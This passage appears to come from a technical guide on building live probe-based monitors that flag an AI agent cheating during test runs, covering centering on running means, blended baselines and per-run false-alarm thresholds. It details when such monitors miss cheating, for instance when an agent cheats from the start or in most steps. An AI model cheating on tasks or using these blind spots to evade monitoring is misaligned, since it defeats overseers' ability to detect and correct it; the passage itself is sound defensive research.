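Centering on the mean of a complete test episode works for reviewing finished runs, but a live monitor can only average the steps so far, so its mean changes at every step. Suppose an agent first cheats at step 5 of a ten-step run. One of the five steps so far is a cheating step, so the centered activation at step 5 contains 0.8v. If the agent then cheats in all five remaining steps, centering the same activation on the full run's mean leaves only 0.4v. To find out what a monitor could have detected in time, the researcher therefore has to replay held-out runs and compute each score using only the steps up to that point.

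Because centering removes each run's average level, using a single threshold remains a problem even on finished runs. In long runs with the same noise as the earlier example, a threshold of 0.82 flags 5 percent of the steps when the agent never cheats. It flags 48 percent of the cheating steps if the agent cheats in a fifth of the run, but only 11 percent if it cheats in four fifths.

Even without centering, a probe's overall performance can hide differences of this kind. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model's answer to a math problem was correct. On held-out problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and well-calibrated probabilities. But at a cutoff of 0.5, it missed 47 percent of the wrong answers when the model could have recovered at every point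 tested, and 81 percent when a single step had put the right answer out of reach. Researchers should report miss rates separately for runs with little cheating and runs with a lot, and for different kinds of cheating.

A live monitor that subtracts a running mean can reduce the early noise, and the loss of the concept when the agent cheats from the start, by blending that mean with the average score of honest steps in earlier runs of the same kind. After m steps, the running mean gets the weight

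m s_a / (m s_a + s_u)

and the earlier runs get the rest, where s_a is the variance of the scores' shifts between episodes and s_u the variance of the noise at each step. With s_a = 1 and s_u = 4, and independent noise, the results are:

| Steps so far | Standard deviation of an honest score, running mean | Standard deviation of an honest score, blended baseline | Concept left in the blended score if the agent has always cheated |
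|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no baseline yet | 2.24 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.19 | 80% |
| 4 | 2.24 | 2.12 | 50% |
| 12 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 25% |

The blended score has nearly the same spread throughout the run, so one threshold can work at every step. With the running mean alone, the threshold has to start about 40 percent higher to give the same rate of false alarms. But the blend depends on earlier runs resembling the current one, so an honest run with an unusual subject may set off an alarm in its first few steps.

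The false alarm rate should also be calculated per run rather than per step. If 1 percent of honest steps cause a false alarm and scores are independent, about 40 percent of honest fifty-step runs will have at least one. To set a per-run threshold, the researcher can replay a set of honest runs and record each run's highest score. With 99 such runs, a threshold equal to the fifth-highest of these scores gives a new honest run a 5 percent chance of exceeding it.

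That figure holds only if the new run comes from the same mix of tasks as the 99 runs, and those runs were not used to fit the probe or choose its layer. If the 99 runs come from only ten tasks, the threshold may be quite wrong for an eleventh. Testing the monitor on another set of held-out runs then shows how much cheating it catches at that threshold, and how many steps it takes to catch it after the cheating begins.
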